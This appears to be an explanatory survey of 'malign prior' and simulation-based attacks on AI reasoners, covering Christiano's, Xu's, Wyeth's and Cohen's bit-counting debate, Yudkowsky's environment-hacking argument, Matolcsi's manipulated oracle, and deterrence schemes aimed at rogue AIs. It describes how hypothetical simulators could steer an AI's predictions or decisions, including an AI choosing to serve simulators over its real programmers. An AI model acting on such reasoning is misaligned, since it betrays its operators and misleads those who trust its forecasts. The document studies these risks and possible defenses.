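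A superintelligence with a logical decision theory instead chooses as if it controlled both its own action and the AI's expectation of that action. The AI forms its expectation by modeling the superintelligence's decision, and an accurate model produces the same result as the decision itself. Only outcomes in which the action matches the expectation are then possible. Running the simulations yields 999,999 and not running them yields 0, so the superintelligence runs them. The AI predicts this and concludes that it is probably in a simulation.

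The superintelligence would prefer the third row, where it gets the prize without running the simulations. Yudkowsky says it would rather have the AI believe in the simulations than use any resources on them, but an AI with a good enough model would recognize the bluff. The model doesn't have to be especially good. If running the simulations raises the probability that the AI expects them by only one in a thousand, the superintelligence gains 1,000 units on average by using 1.

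The connection may not even be this strong. An AI far less capable than the superintelligence can't simulate its thinking in detail, and would probably rely on a short argument such as "an agent with so much to gain will surely do it". The AI would then reach the same conclusion whatever any particular superintelligence decides, so the superintelligence has no reason to actually do it. The AI would see that the argument was wrong if it thought a little further. So the attack seems most credible against an AI that is good at predicting minds more capable than its own. A less capable AI may still make the mistake without anyone having attacked it.

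### How much the copies count

The 99.9 percent figure above assumed that the simulator exists. Suppose instead that the AI assigns a probability q of 0.01 to a world with a simulator that runs N = 1,000 copies of it, and 0.99 to an ordinary world in which it has no copies. The probability that it is in a simulation then depends on which of two rules of anthropic reasoning it uses, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the *self-sampling assumption* and the *self-indication assumption*.

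Under self-sampling, the AI reasons as if someone had picked it at random from the observers who actually exist. For now, let "observers" mean only AIs that it can't tell from itself. Both worlds contain at least one such AI, so its inputs don't favor either world, and the simulator's world keeps its probability of 0.01. In that world, 1,000 of the 1,001 observers are simulated. The AI's probability of being in a simulation is therefore 0.01 × 1,000/1,001, or just under 0.01.

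Under self-indication, the AI also counts its own existence as evidence for worlds with more candidates in them. It multiplies each world's probability by the number of AIs it might be there, which gives 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01 for the simulator's world and 0.99 for the ordinary one. The total is 11, of which the simulated copies account for 10. The probability is

qN / (qN + 1) = 10/11, or about 0.91.

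If the AI serves the most probable cause of its keystrokes, it serves its real programmers under self-sampling and the simulator under self-indication. With a million copies, self-indication puts the probability that the simulator is the cause at 0.9999, while self-sampling still puts it slightly below 0.01. A simulator can use more computing power to run more copies, which raises this probability under self-indication but never lifts it above q under this form of self-sampling.

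But the AI's decision-theoretic argument affects q, the probability that a simulator exists. If the argument convinces the AI that q is 0.9, the probability that the AI is in a simulation is 0.899 under self-sampling and 0.999 under self-indication. The choice of rule therefore matters most while the AI doubts that anyone would run the simulations.

How well self-sampling protects the AI also depends on which observers are counted. Suppose both worlds also contain a million people, and the AI counts them as observers it might have been. In the ordinary world, a random observer has about one chance in a million of being this AI. In the simulator's world, the chance is about one in a thousand. Finding that it is this AI therefore favors the simulator's world by a factor of about 1,000, which raises the probability of being in a simulation to 0.91, the same as under self-indication. Self-sampling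 keeps the figure near 0.01 only if the AI leaves out nearly everyone who isn't like it.

Self-indication also has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the other does. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as probable. Most people find this absurd, but philosophers haven't agreed on a rule that avoids it without some other strange result. An AI's designers would still have to choose a rule or let the AI choose one.

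### Whether the belief would be a mistake

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has done much to develop the argument, doubts that a well-designed AI would spread its belief evenly over all the observers it might be. In *We can imagine two regimes*, Christiano (2015) discusses an AI that is 99.999 percent sure it is in a simulation. Such an AI could make tens of thousands of errors, which would be dire. He considers this a failure of learning, because a good learner should have noticed after a hundred predictions that the ones assuming a simulation don't come true.

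Suppose a learner weighs two predictors. The first always assumes a simulation and gives the ordinary next input a probability of 1 in 100,000. The second ignores simulations and gives that input a probability of nearly 1. Even if the first starts with a million times the weight of the second, after two ordinary inputs the second has about 10,000 times the weight of the first. Christiano points out that AIXI learns in this way, since its hypotheses include predictors that reject the simulation argument, some of them quite simple. He leaves open whether AIXI would give simulations a probability of 50 percent or 99.999 percent, but he is confident that it wouldn't approach certainty.

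An AI that gives equal weight to every observer it could be may never learn from failed predictions that it isn't simulated. Suppose a simulator runs a thousand copies of the AI whose inputs stay ordinary for a hundred steps and then change. After a hundred ordinary inputs, the AI could be any of the thousand copies or the one real AI, so it expects the next input to change. If the simulator also runs a thousand new copies for every other length of history, the real AI can make the same wrong prediction at every step without becoming less confident.

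Learning from errors also may not guard against a predictor that predicts ordinary inputs until one decisive moment and whatever the simulator wants after that. Such a predictor makes no mistakes before that moment, so its weight by then depends on its starting weight. Christiano accepts that even a few errors could be dangerous, partly because every prediction system might make the same error at once.

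Yudkowsky questions whether the belief is an error. If an AI falls for the attack only when it correctly forecasts that superintelligences are running millions of simulations, he expects superintelligences to run them, so most AIs with these inputs really would be in simulations. A safeguard that only removes false beliefs would not remove this one. Christiano thinks that calling such beliefs true or false presupposes too much philosophy. Both may be right, but the AI's programmers can object to its belief without settling whether it is true, because they care about what the AI outside the simulations does.

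### An honest oracle goes wrong

David Matolcsi thought that discussions of this problem had become too tied to the universal prior, so in 2024 he wrote a story that doesn't depend on it. In the story, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the most likely observable outcome of a decision. A neighboring alien civilization demands territory, and the humans must give in or go to war. They ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

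By any normal calculation, the humans would win easily and the demands are unjust, so war should get the higher figure. But the oracle remembers the simulation argument. In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman", posthuman civilizations almost never run many simulations of their history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The oracle notes that a simulation needn't cover all of history. One containing only an oracle, its inputs and an important question would be short and take little compute, and there could be millions of them for every real decision.

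The oracle then considers why anyone would run such simulations. One natural reason is to influence real oracles that reason as it does. It has studied which civilizations are likely to arise and judges that the aliens' values are more common than humanity's, so a simulator is more likely than not to favor the aliens. Such a simulator would show the oracle a President who is unhappy after a war and happy after a surrender. The oracle therefore reports that surrender is more likely to win approval.

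Suppose, using invented figures, that in the real world there is an 80 percent chance the President would approve of a war and a 30 percent chance the President would approve of giving in. The oracle is 90 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and at first assumes that every simulator favors the aliens. It therefore forecasts an 8 percent chance of approval for war (0.1 × 0.8) and a 93 percent chance of approval for giving in (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9).

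One reader objected that the oracle can't know whose simulation it is in, since humans might have won the war and later run their own simulations to push oracles the other way. If the simulators are evenly divided, their influence cancels out and the forecast again favors war, by 53 percent to 48. But with these figures, the forecast favors giving in once about 53 percent of the simulators side with the aliens. The objection shows that the oracle needs some information about the simulators' values, but it may not need much. Matolcsi adds that all simulators share at least one interest, which is for humanity to hand power to an AI that will work out what simulators want and do it.

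When the humans transfer the border planets, a poor farmer asks why anyone interested only in the oracle would simulate his life in such detail. He has good reason to think he is in the real world. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has just heard from him. One fault Matolcsi identifies in the arrangement is that the humans and the oracle have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation, and the humans follow a forecast that makes sense only from the oracle's position.

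He thinks a second fault matters more. The humans asked the oracle for a probability, when they should have cared about how much depends on the decision in each case. The oracle answered honestly, but the simulators could change that probability. Large parts of the universe are at stake in the real world, while almost nothing is at stake in a simulation that takes few resources to run. If the real decision matters a million times as much, even a 10 percent chance that it is real outweighs everything else, and they should fight.

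This makes the story broader than Yudkowsky's argument in one respect, because his third condition doesn't apply to an oracle with no preferences about its programmers. The manipulation works because humans act on the oracle's forecasts. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the near future, and the least secure step is surely the oracle's guess about which values are most common in the universe. Still, the story shows that the manipulation can work without any particular formula for simplicity, as long as the AI takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation and people trust its predictions.

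### From deterrence to attack

The idea began as a way for humans to influence a hostile AI. The philosopher Adam Elga had described a version with a human target in 2004. Dr. Evil, in a base on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message saying that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him in a perfect copy of his base, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell which of the two he is. Elga argued that he should give each possibility equal probability, and so should surrender. The choice between self-sampling and self-indication makes no difference here, because the duplicate's existence isn't in doubt.

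Rolf Nelson reached a similar idea independently and proposed using it on AIs, in a 2007 message to the SL4 mailing list. In his example, a rogue AI in 2040 is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to calculate some quantity C to 400 decimal places. Nelson proposes to promise publicly in 2007 that, if humanity gets a friendly AI instead, he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have been, with the same beliefs, goals and observations. He will switch the copy off before it can calculate C if it tries to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it becomes friendly. A real rogue AI that has read the promise can't be sure that it isn't the copy.

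Suppose a real rogue AI is certain to finish its calculation if it destroys the Earth, and has a 90 percent chance if it spares the Earth, whether or not it is a copy. It should spare the Earth if it thinks it is more than 10 percent likely to be the copy. With the figures from the earlier example, an AI using the narrow form of self-sampling would put this probability at 1 percent and destroy the Earth, while one using self-indication would put it at 91 percent and spare it.

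Nelson also had a cleverer version, in which he would ask the friendly AI what promise would have worked best and then act as though he had made it. Readers objected, among other things, that the rogue AI might alter itself before looking at the outside world so that it couldn't understand such promises. The reward also has to be something a simulation can provide. Finishing a calculation qualifies, but an AI that wants real paperclips may not care about simulated ones.

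In *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson (2007) noted the resemblance to Elga's argument and suspected that Elga wouldn't surrender if he were really in Dr. Evil's position. Earlier that month, Nelson had listed ways an AI might be immune. It might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or reason in a way that irrationally ruled them out. Its designers might have given it an axiom that its world is real, or evolution might have produced one. It might make many simulated copies of itself. Or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or include never letting anyone manipulate it. He thought deterrence had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing, given the stakes. Anyone trying to protect a friendly AI could look for defenses in the same list, though Nelson thought that AIs with the first four kinds of immunity would on average achieve less of what they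 wanted.

Nelson had asked how a friendly AI could influence a rogue one. Yudkowsky credits Christiano with seeing the idea as a security problem, which raised the question of how anyone could influence our own AI. Christiano had been writing about weaknesses in formal designs for some time, and *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) is an early example. Yudkowsky at first called the attack "Christiano's hack". Christiano asked him not to, saying that several other people had probably seen the problem before he wrote about it. Christiano also thought that researchers should work on less exotic failures first.

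Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the original use under the name *anthropic capture*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide from the same year, lists it among the book's methods of limiting what an AI can do, along with isolating the AI and setting tripwires that shut it down. The captured AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward.

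*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) develops Nelson's plan further and gives the same history of it. Matolcsi's version addresses the paperclip problem by offering a reward outside the simulation. If humanity ever controls a large part of the universe, it should simulate young AIs that have just taken over their worlds, and give 10 real planets to each one that leaves its humans alone. A real AI that spares the Earth loses 1 planet, so an AI that wants as many planets as possible should accept the bargain if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is above 1 in 11.

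Matolcsi also hopes that future AIs will read his post and take it as evidence that someone may keep the promise. The promise might persuade a hostile AI to spare the Earth, but an AI open to this kind of persuasion would also have to consider every other simulator's offer. Those offers could lead a friendly AI to give the Earth away.

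## Whether a simulation can be the simpler explanation

An AI that uses the universal prior weighs hypotheses by program length rather than by counting copies of itself, and this seems to protect it from simulators. A program that models a camera on Earth has to include physics, the Earth and the camera. A program that models someone simulating that camera seems to need all of this plus the simulator. If the simulator took 200 extra bits, the second program's prior weight would be 2^−200 times the first's, and a trillion copies would make up for only about 40 of those bits.

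In 2016 Christiano argued that the simulator may add no complexity to a hypothesis. A short program can compute a universe in which simulators evolve by themselves, so it doesn't have to describe them. If he is right, the universal prior is a *malign prior*, one that gives significant weight to hypotheses containing agents who want to steer the reasoner's predictions.

### Why a detour can be shorter

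*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives a fuller account of the argument and illustrates it with a deliberately awkward version of the programming language Python. Programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks, so a program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000 characters. But Python has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as a program. The command takes 40 characters, its parentheses and quotation marks take four, and the quoted program can be 1,000 characters of ordinary Python, for a total of 1,044. The shortest way to write almost any program in the awkward language is therefore to switch to ordinary Python. If the awkward language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it.

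Suppose the task is to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room, and another simulates the whole Earth. A third simulates our universe from its beginning and then picks out the person. The third may be the shortest, because the early universe was probably simpler than the Earth is now, and the universal prior doesn't penalize its long running time. A fourth program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and then output what the person types in their simulation. If that universe is simple enough, the fourth program may be the shortest of all.

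### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagined that people build a camera for an AI in 2020, feed its record to the universal prior, and use the predictions to make decisions with large economic consequences. The obvious program for producing this record computes our universe and then reads the camera's data from it. It needs a *pointer*, the part of a hypothesis that specifies where in the modeled world the inputs come from. The pointer must specify one planet among a vast number, one sensor on that planet, and how the sensor turns light into bits. The laws of nature don't single out this camera, so the pointer is long, and a competing program could be shorter.

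The competing program starts by simulating a universe with very simple laws. Christiano guessed that a Turing machine with only two to four internal states could compute a universe rich enough for life. If the program runs long enough, agents with preferences will probably evolve somewhere in that universe, spread, and control most of it. The program then reads its output from an easily described place, such as one cell of a cellular automaton at regular intervals.

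The agents work out their own physics, see that it is simple, and realize that programs containing their universe have significant weight in the universal prior. They then list the easiest ways for a program to read bits from their universe and write a message in those places. In Xu's example of such an output channel, a program simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, outputs a bit every hour, 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone able to move the iron would control the output. This program is complicated and has very little weight, so the agents would look for simpler channels, and they could use many at once.

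The agents' message consists of the camera's record, which they predict by studying civilizations like ours, followed by whatever they want the AI to believe next. They can write this message without running a copy of the AI, whereas in the attack that Yudkowsky describes, they do run copies. The question about bits is similar in both cases, because a program has to find its output in a universe that someone else controls.

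A program that predicts well for a while and then misleads the AI doesn't have to be longer than one that just predicts well. It would be longer if it contained the switch to misleading, but here it contains only the simple laws that eventually produce the agents, who then decide to mislead the AI.

A more serious difficulty is that the agents evolve late in their universe's history. A program that starts reading its universe at step zero will have produced a long output before anyone evolves to control it. If it starts later, it has to specify when. Xu replies that the camera's program also needs a starting time, and that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A program could also start reading when a particular signal appears. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, has pointed out that an arbitrary late time may still take too many bits to specify. This is a smaller problem for agents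 who only have to write a message, because they can wait for a time that is easy to describe.

Xu tries to estimate how many bits these agents need, using Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very simple rules and very complicated behavior. In a suitable programming language, its rules take about 4 bytes. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells and 2 bytes for a rule about which cell to read, and settles on a rough total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. By contrast, an AI about to make an important decision would have at least a million bytes of information in its record, so every program that matches the record has to be about that long.

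The 8-byte figure is the least certain number here, because nobody knows whether any 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life. The comparison with a million bytes also shows less than it seems to, because the camera's own program can use just as many bytes. Which program is simpler depends on the difference between their lengths.

### Adding up the bits

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, gives names to the two universes. The AI makes its predictions in Predictoria, and the simulators live in Adversaria. He quotes a way of comparing them from Wei Dai, who assumes for simplicity that both universes have the same deterministic laws but begin differently. The length of each hypothesis is then

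laws of physics + starting conditions (given the laws) + pointer (given both).

With invented numbers, the comparison might look like this.

| | Real camera | Simulated camera |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Pointer | 150 bits | 140 bits |
| Total | 650 bits | 640 bits |

The simulation's description is 10 bits shorter, so the odds in its favor are 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1. If its pointer took 160 bits instead, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in favor of the real camera. Those 20 extra bits in one part of the description would take the AI from 99.9 percent sure that it is in a simulation to 99.9 percent sure that it isn't.

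The table leaves out the simulators' computers and plans because Adversaria's history produces them, just as our history produced the camera. A program generates the whole history by running the laws forward from the start.

Dai argues that simulations could outweigh the real Predictoria by their number, even if none has a shorter pointer. He imagines a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. If it takes 150 bits to point to each one, each has the same weight as the real Predictoria, and together they have a trillion times as much. Perhaps only one civilization in a thousand would ever do this, but that only reduces the reconstructions' advantage from about 40 bits to about 30.

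In a later discussion, Wyeth denied that running a trillion simulations instead of one multiplies their weight by a trillion. Whether this is right depends on how many bits it takes to describe where the copies are. The pointers within one universe have a total weight of at most 1. A copy in a place that takes 20 bits to describe already has a weight of about a millionth, so adding more copies can multiply the simulations' weight by at most about a million. But if every copy is in a place that takes 150 bits to describe, a trillion copies do have a trillion times the weight of one.

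Adversaria could also have different laws, which would make the total longer or shorter. Kosoy and Appel suggest in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) that the rule connecting physics to an agent's inputs probably takes more bits than the laws of physics do. If so, the proportions in the table are wrong, and a simulation with a much shorter pointer could be the simpler explanation even if the simulator's physics were entirely different. Wyeth reduces the dispute to roughly a comparison between the length of Adversaria's laws and the length of a pointer to our planet and the predictor on it.

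### The anthropic update

Wyeth at first rejected the argument because the simulators' hypothesis also has to specify the planet. He changed his mind partly because simulators care only about places where someone makes decisions. A program that locates the camera in Predictoria directly has to exclude the insides of stars, clouds of dust and everything else that could supply a string of bits. The simulators' choice of target already excludes those places, so their hypothesis needs less information to locate the camera.

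Christiano calls this advantage the *anthropic update*. He told a reader who doubted the argument that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, just more important. Suppose the Earth has a quadrillion places that are equally easy to describe, and only one of them is this camera. An ordinary program needs about 50 bits to pick it out. Simulators who want to influence a thousand cameras, including this one, can divide their efforts equally among them, which takes only 10 bits per camera. This uses 40 fewer bits without adding anything to the program, because the evolved agents running the simulation choose the cameras.

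Simulators can also consider which universal machine the AI's prior uses, since some machines make the simulators' universe much easier to describe than others. They would ignore AIs whose machines put them at a disadvantage. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion predictors use a machine that suits a given group of simulators, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together, these guesses give the simulators an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

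These savings matter only if a program that predicts truthfully can't have them too. Such a program could search possible worlds for data that someone will use in an important decision, and then predict that data. This instruction is short in English, but in machine code it needs definitions of "important" and "decision" and a description of the universal prior itself. Christiano thinks these definitions would take far more bits than specifying a simple universe whose inhabitants know what decisions are because they make them.

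Wyeth points out that this only works if the simulators evolve. If a program had to define intelligence explicitly, it could use the same definition to find the AI in Predictoria, and Adversaria would be unnecessary. He isn't sure whether Adversaria's physics takes longer to describe than the pointer it replaces, but he thinks the extra length can't be large, because intelligent life would fill Adversaria and so be easy to specify there. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, though he guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

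### Weighing observers by their descriptions

Some people use the same sum of bits as a general rule of anthropic reasoning. The rule is called UDASSA, from the universal distribution and an "absolute self-sampling assumption", and Dai and the computer scientist Hal Finney helped to develop it. It gives each observer the weight

2^−(bits for the world + bits for a pointer to the observer).

This handles the presumptuous philosopher problem rather well. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other, picking out one of them takes about 40 more bits, so each has about a trillionth of the weight. The two theories then have about the same total weight, and the physicists still need to do their experiment to decide between them.

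Strangely, the rule also makes an observer's location matter. If two copies of an AI have the same experiences, but pointing to one takes 30 bits and pointing to the other takes 40, the AI should consider itself 1,024 times as likely to be the first. A simulator could therefore give its simulation more weight by moving one copy somewhere easier to point to, instead of making more copies. In a review of Xu's account, Kosoy imagines simulators doing this by encoding the AI's point of view in the simplest microscopic features of their universe that they can control.

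The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the universal distribution appealing but thinks the case for it is far from conclusive. He also observes that UDASSA's supporters tend to think that reality consists of mathematical or informational structures, that all such structures may exist in the same way, and that a computation might be conscious even if nothing ever runs it. Someone who rejects these views has less reason to accept UDASSA as an account of who they are likely to be. But rejecting UDASSA wouldn't protect an AI that predicts its inputs with the universal prior, because each of its hypotheses already consists of a world and a pointer, and the AI weighs each hypothesis by the combined length of the two, whatever its designers think about UDASSA.

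### Whether simulators can know where to write

About five years after Christiano set out his argument, the AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that the simulators couldn't know how to influence their program's output. He pictured the program as a machine with several tapes. The simulators' universe exists on the work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the simulators couldn't find out what is on it by experiment. They also couldn't infer it by assuming that the machine is simple, because for every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0.

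In one of Cohen's examples, the inhabitants know all about their own universe but nothing about the machine's 80 output instructions. Each instruction could be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", so there are 3^80 (about 10^38) equally probable possibilities. Cohen argued that intelligence doesn't help, because nobody can guess a random number better than chance, and that inhabitants who build a beacon in some special-looking place are just being superstitious. He added that if someone is still running their universe to make predictions, the universe's output must have been right so far. The inhabitants would therefore do best to carry on as usual, since the first wrong prediction would end their world.

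Christiano replied that they would aim at channels that have not produced any output yet, just as the camera's program produces nothing until the camera exists. He also addressed the symmetry between 0 and 1. Suppose the camera's record is 0110 and the inhabitants want the AI to expect a 1 next. They send out particles of two different energies, one for each digit, to spell 01101. A program that swaps the two digits outputs 10010, which contradicts the record at the first digit. The AI discards that program and keeps the one that reads the digits as intended, which predicts a 1.

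This seems to defeat Cohen's claim that the inhabitants can't do better than chance. They don't know how any particular program will read their signal, but they don't need to, because the AI's data eliminate the programs that misread it. The equal probability of "write 0" and "write 1" halves the weight of the programs that read the inhabitants' signal, but it also halves the weight of the programs that read the camera.

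The surviving programs may still have little weight. Christiano pointed out that almost every rule for reading bits from a universe produces garbage, and only a tiny fraction of rules read one particular camera on Earth. The people who built that camera weren't trying to make it easy to find, but the simulators would try to make theirs easy to find, and they could use unprecedented particle energies, clumps of matter the size of stars, and a quadrillion cameras all at once. He acknowledged that the simulators live late in the history of a large and busy universe, where it may take more bits to find anything, but he considered this disadvantage minor.

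Cohen answered that the simulators' messages are harmless unless they imitate the right camera, so both explanations need bits to specify that camera. The simulators' only advantage is then the anthropic update, which a program could also perform directly, without any agents. He gave rough estimates of the bits each approach would need, as 50 percent intervals for the numbers he would settle on after an hour's thought.

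| What the program has to specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| Their output channel has not yet started | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead at some point | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for simulators | 96 bits | |
| Direct search for important data | 30 bits | 18–100 |

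On these figures the honest search is 66 bits shorter, which gives it nearly 10^20 times the weight of the simulators.

The simulators' two decisions together take 20 bits, which means that only one civilization in a million would try to influence predictors. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He also thought Cohen was comparing the wrong things, because if one program can search possible worlds for important data, another can search them for the kind of signals simulators would build. This second search would replace the first three rows of the table. He expected such signals to be easier to specify than important predictors.

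Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits and lowered his estimate for guessing the channel from 40 to 25. But he didn't see why searching for signals should be so much simpler than searching for important data. He tentatively estimated that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The exchange ended with Cohen asking Christiano to explain. By then they disagreed by fewer bits than the uncertainty in several of Cohen's estimates, so neither had shown which program was shorter.

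### When the expected intervention doesn't come

A simulation that never departs from the real world does no harm, so a complete hypothesis about malicious simulators must also specify when they interfere. Wyeth argues that this makes the hypotheses lose weight over time. If a program predicts ordinary inputs until some moment and an altered input at that moment, the AI discards the program when that input turns out to be ordinary.

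Suppose the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and that, as each important moment approaches, half the probability still assigned to simulations belongs to programs that would interfere at that moment. Each moment that passes without interference halves the odds, so they are even after ten. After ten more, the real camera is 1,024 times as probable as the simulation.

Wyeth expects simulators to intervene at pivotal moments, which he thinks have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^k descriptions shorter than k bits, so moments with short descriptions must eventually become rare. An AI that goes long enough without an intervention will therefore learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But the number of bits needed to describe the present moment grows very slowly, and Wyeth concedes that the AI could remain somewhat afraid of the simulators for many years, especially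 around important decisions.

Dai answers that simulators can start again from the present. Once a simulation has departed from the real world and served its purpose, they can stop it and use the computer for a new one. The new simulation begins from a copy of Predictoria as it is now, with a history in which nothing strange has happened. The number of simulations that match the AI's record would then stay constant, and Dai concludes that their combined weight doesn't fall relative to the real Predictoria.

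This would be correct for an AI that gave equal weight to every copy running at the moment, but it can't be correct indefinitely for the universal prior. A program that points to a restarted simulation was in the prior from the beginning, and its weight didn't increase when the simulators restarted. New inputs only remove programs, so the simulations' combined weight can never rise relative to the real camera's program, and it falls whenever the AI expects an intervention that doesn't come. Restarting can slow the decline by leaving more programs whose interventions are still in the future, but the combined weight of those programs is finite.

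Solomonoff's error bound also limits how often the AI can be badly wrong. If the program for the real camera is 650 bits long, the limit is 650 times. But the AI may face far fewer critical decisions than that, so it could get all of them wrong without exceeding the bound.

### The calculation that would settle it

To settle the question for one AI, someone would have to fix the universal machine and consider every program that matches the AI's record up to an important decision. They would add up the weights of the programs that read a real camera or model it faithfully, then do the same for the programs whose next output somebody is steering. The sums need to include more than the shortest program of each kind, because many slightly longer programs can together outweigh one short one. Dividing the second sum by the first would give the odds that the AI's next prediction is under someone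 else's control.

Nobody can compare the two sides' weights exactly, because the universal prior is uncomputable. A working program that reproduces the camera's record from known physics would establish a lower bound on the weight of honest programs. A specific simple universe in which agents demonstrably evolve and try to influence predictors could do the same for the simulators, but nobody has found one. Even with both lower bounds, proving that one side outweighs the other would require an upper bound on the lighter side's weight. That means ruling out shorter programs, and no general method can do this.

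Estimates don't help much either, because the differences in this debate are mostly between 10 and 70 bits, which a change of machine could easily reverse. The choice of machine also isn't neutral, because simulators would concentrate on AIs whose machines favor them. Xu adds that the argument is closer to a claim that something exists than to one about every case. Even if most simple universes contain no agents, or agents with no interest in our predictions, a single exception with a short enough description could make the prior malign.

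## Whether seeing itself as physical protects an AI

Many of the bits counted in this debate belong to the pointer, which specifies where in a world to find the AI's inputs. AIXI needs a long pointer because its hypotheses don't specify what kind of thing receives the inputs. A naturalized reasoner already believes it is a computer in the physical world, so it might not need bits to rule out stars and clouds of dust. If so, simulators would lose much of their advantage.

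Yudkowsky, however, considers naturalized induction a weakness. *Probable environment hacking* lists it, "or some similar framework", among the conditions under which the attack works by default. Kosoy and Wyeth think reasoners that aren't naturalized are the vulnerable ones.

### How naturalized reasoning could help an attacker

Simulators can mislead an AI about the causes of its inputs only if it has beliefs about those causes. An AI that sees itself as physical can also be uncertain about where it is running. If engineers copy it from a server in a white room to one in a blue room, it has to work out which server it is on. It can use the same reasoning to consider whether it is on one of a thousand other servers in a distant galaxy. The better it understands its own design, the better it can judge whether a simulator could build something it couldn't distinguish from itself. AIXI is never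 uncertain about where it is running, because none of its standard hypotheses contain a copy of it.

This doesn't make AIXI safe, because Christiano's simulators can fake its percepts without running it. AIXI's programs also model the causes of its inputs, so "some similar framework" may well include AIXI. Yudkowsky's condition separates AIs that reason about causes from AIs that don't, and he doesn't claim that a Cartesian agent would resist the attack better than a naturalized one.

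### Wyeth's change of mind

Wyeth used to think there was no attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he explains that he trusted the universal prior to give sound conclusions. If it gave a high probability to being in a simulation whose simulators were about to interfere, he thought people should take that possibility seriously too. On this view, an AI that acted on the conclusion would be acting on a justified belief, so it wouldn't have been tricked.

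Wyeth changed his mind at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, mainly because of an explanation by Sam Eisenstat, another researcher. Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that it is running on a computer. People know that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior leaves this out. Wyeth says this should have worried him sooner, because a security engineer who finds a false assumption expects someone to exploit it, even before anyone has worked out how.

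The earlier example of one camera among a quadrillion places on Earth shows how much this could matter. Simulators who cared about only a thousand important cameras needed 10 bits to pick it out, 40 fewer than an ordinary program. Suppose that Earth has a thousand computers doing induction, and that the AI's prior already assumes its inputs go to one of them. The honest hypothesis then also needs only 10 bits, because the AI's knowledge of itself is part of the prior and adds nothing to the length of any program. The simulators lose their 40-bit advantage, and their hypothesis still has to describe their universe.

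Wyeth compares Solomonoff induction to a dualist who thinks his mind could have been attached to anything, and so finds it very unlikely that he would be a thinking being instead of a rock. Someone suggests to him that a thinking being created the universe and takes a personal interest in him because they are alike. He had better find out what this creator wants, or it might overturn the natural order to punish him. Wyeth sums this up as "I think, therefore God exists", and says that Descartes did, in a sense, argue this.

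Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dualist starts with odds of one in a trillion (10^−12) that the creator exists. He believes that a mind assigned at random would end up in a thinking being once in 10^30 tries, whereas the creator would certainly have made him one. Bayes' rule multiplies his odds by 10^30, raising them to 10^18 to 1 in favor of the creator. A physicalist considering the same hypothesis points out that only thinking beings can wonder why they aren't rocks, so in any world that contains thinkers, whoever asks the question is one of them. The observation therefore has a probability of 1 with or without a creator, and the physicalist's odds stay at one in a trillion.

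Wyeth first assumed that Occam's razor would rule out both God and the simulators. He now thinks that Solomonoff induction would give arguments for them more weight than people do, because it would assign a low probability to being inside a robot. In a way that low probability is right, since Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and no robot can run it. A real robot would use an approximation, and Wyeth doesn't know whether the argument applies to approximations.

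One of his readers defended a simple approximation that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. It has an error bound like Solomonoff's, but relative to the best program within those limits. Another reader answered that a program with its own goals can satisfy the bound and still make false predictions at the few moments that matter. He also pointed out that the time limit would usually exclude an exact simulation of our universe, so the best remaining program might be some other reasoner that predicts well but whose goals the bound doesn't restrict.

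### The Holy One and the milkmaid

Kosoy thinks the problem goes well beyond the universal prior. She argues that an AI, including a neural network, is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs, and can work out which civilizations are likely to arise elsewhere. She concludes that a robust defense probably has to change how the hypotheses are stated, because every capable AI has to prefer simple explanations and it would be dangerous to rely on the AI being too weak to think about distant civilizations.

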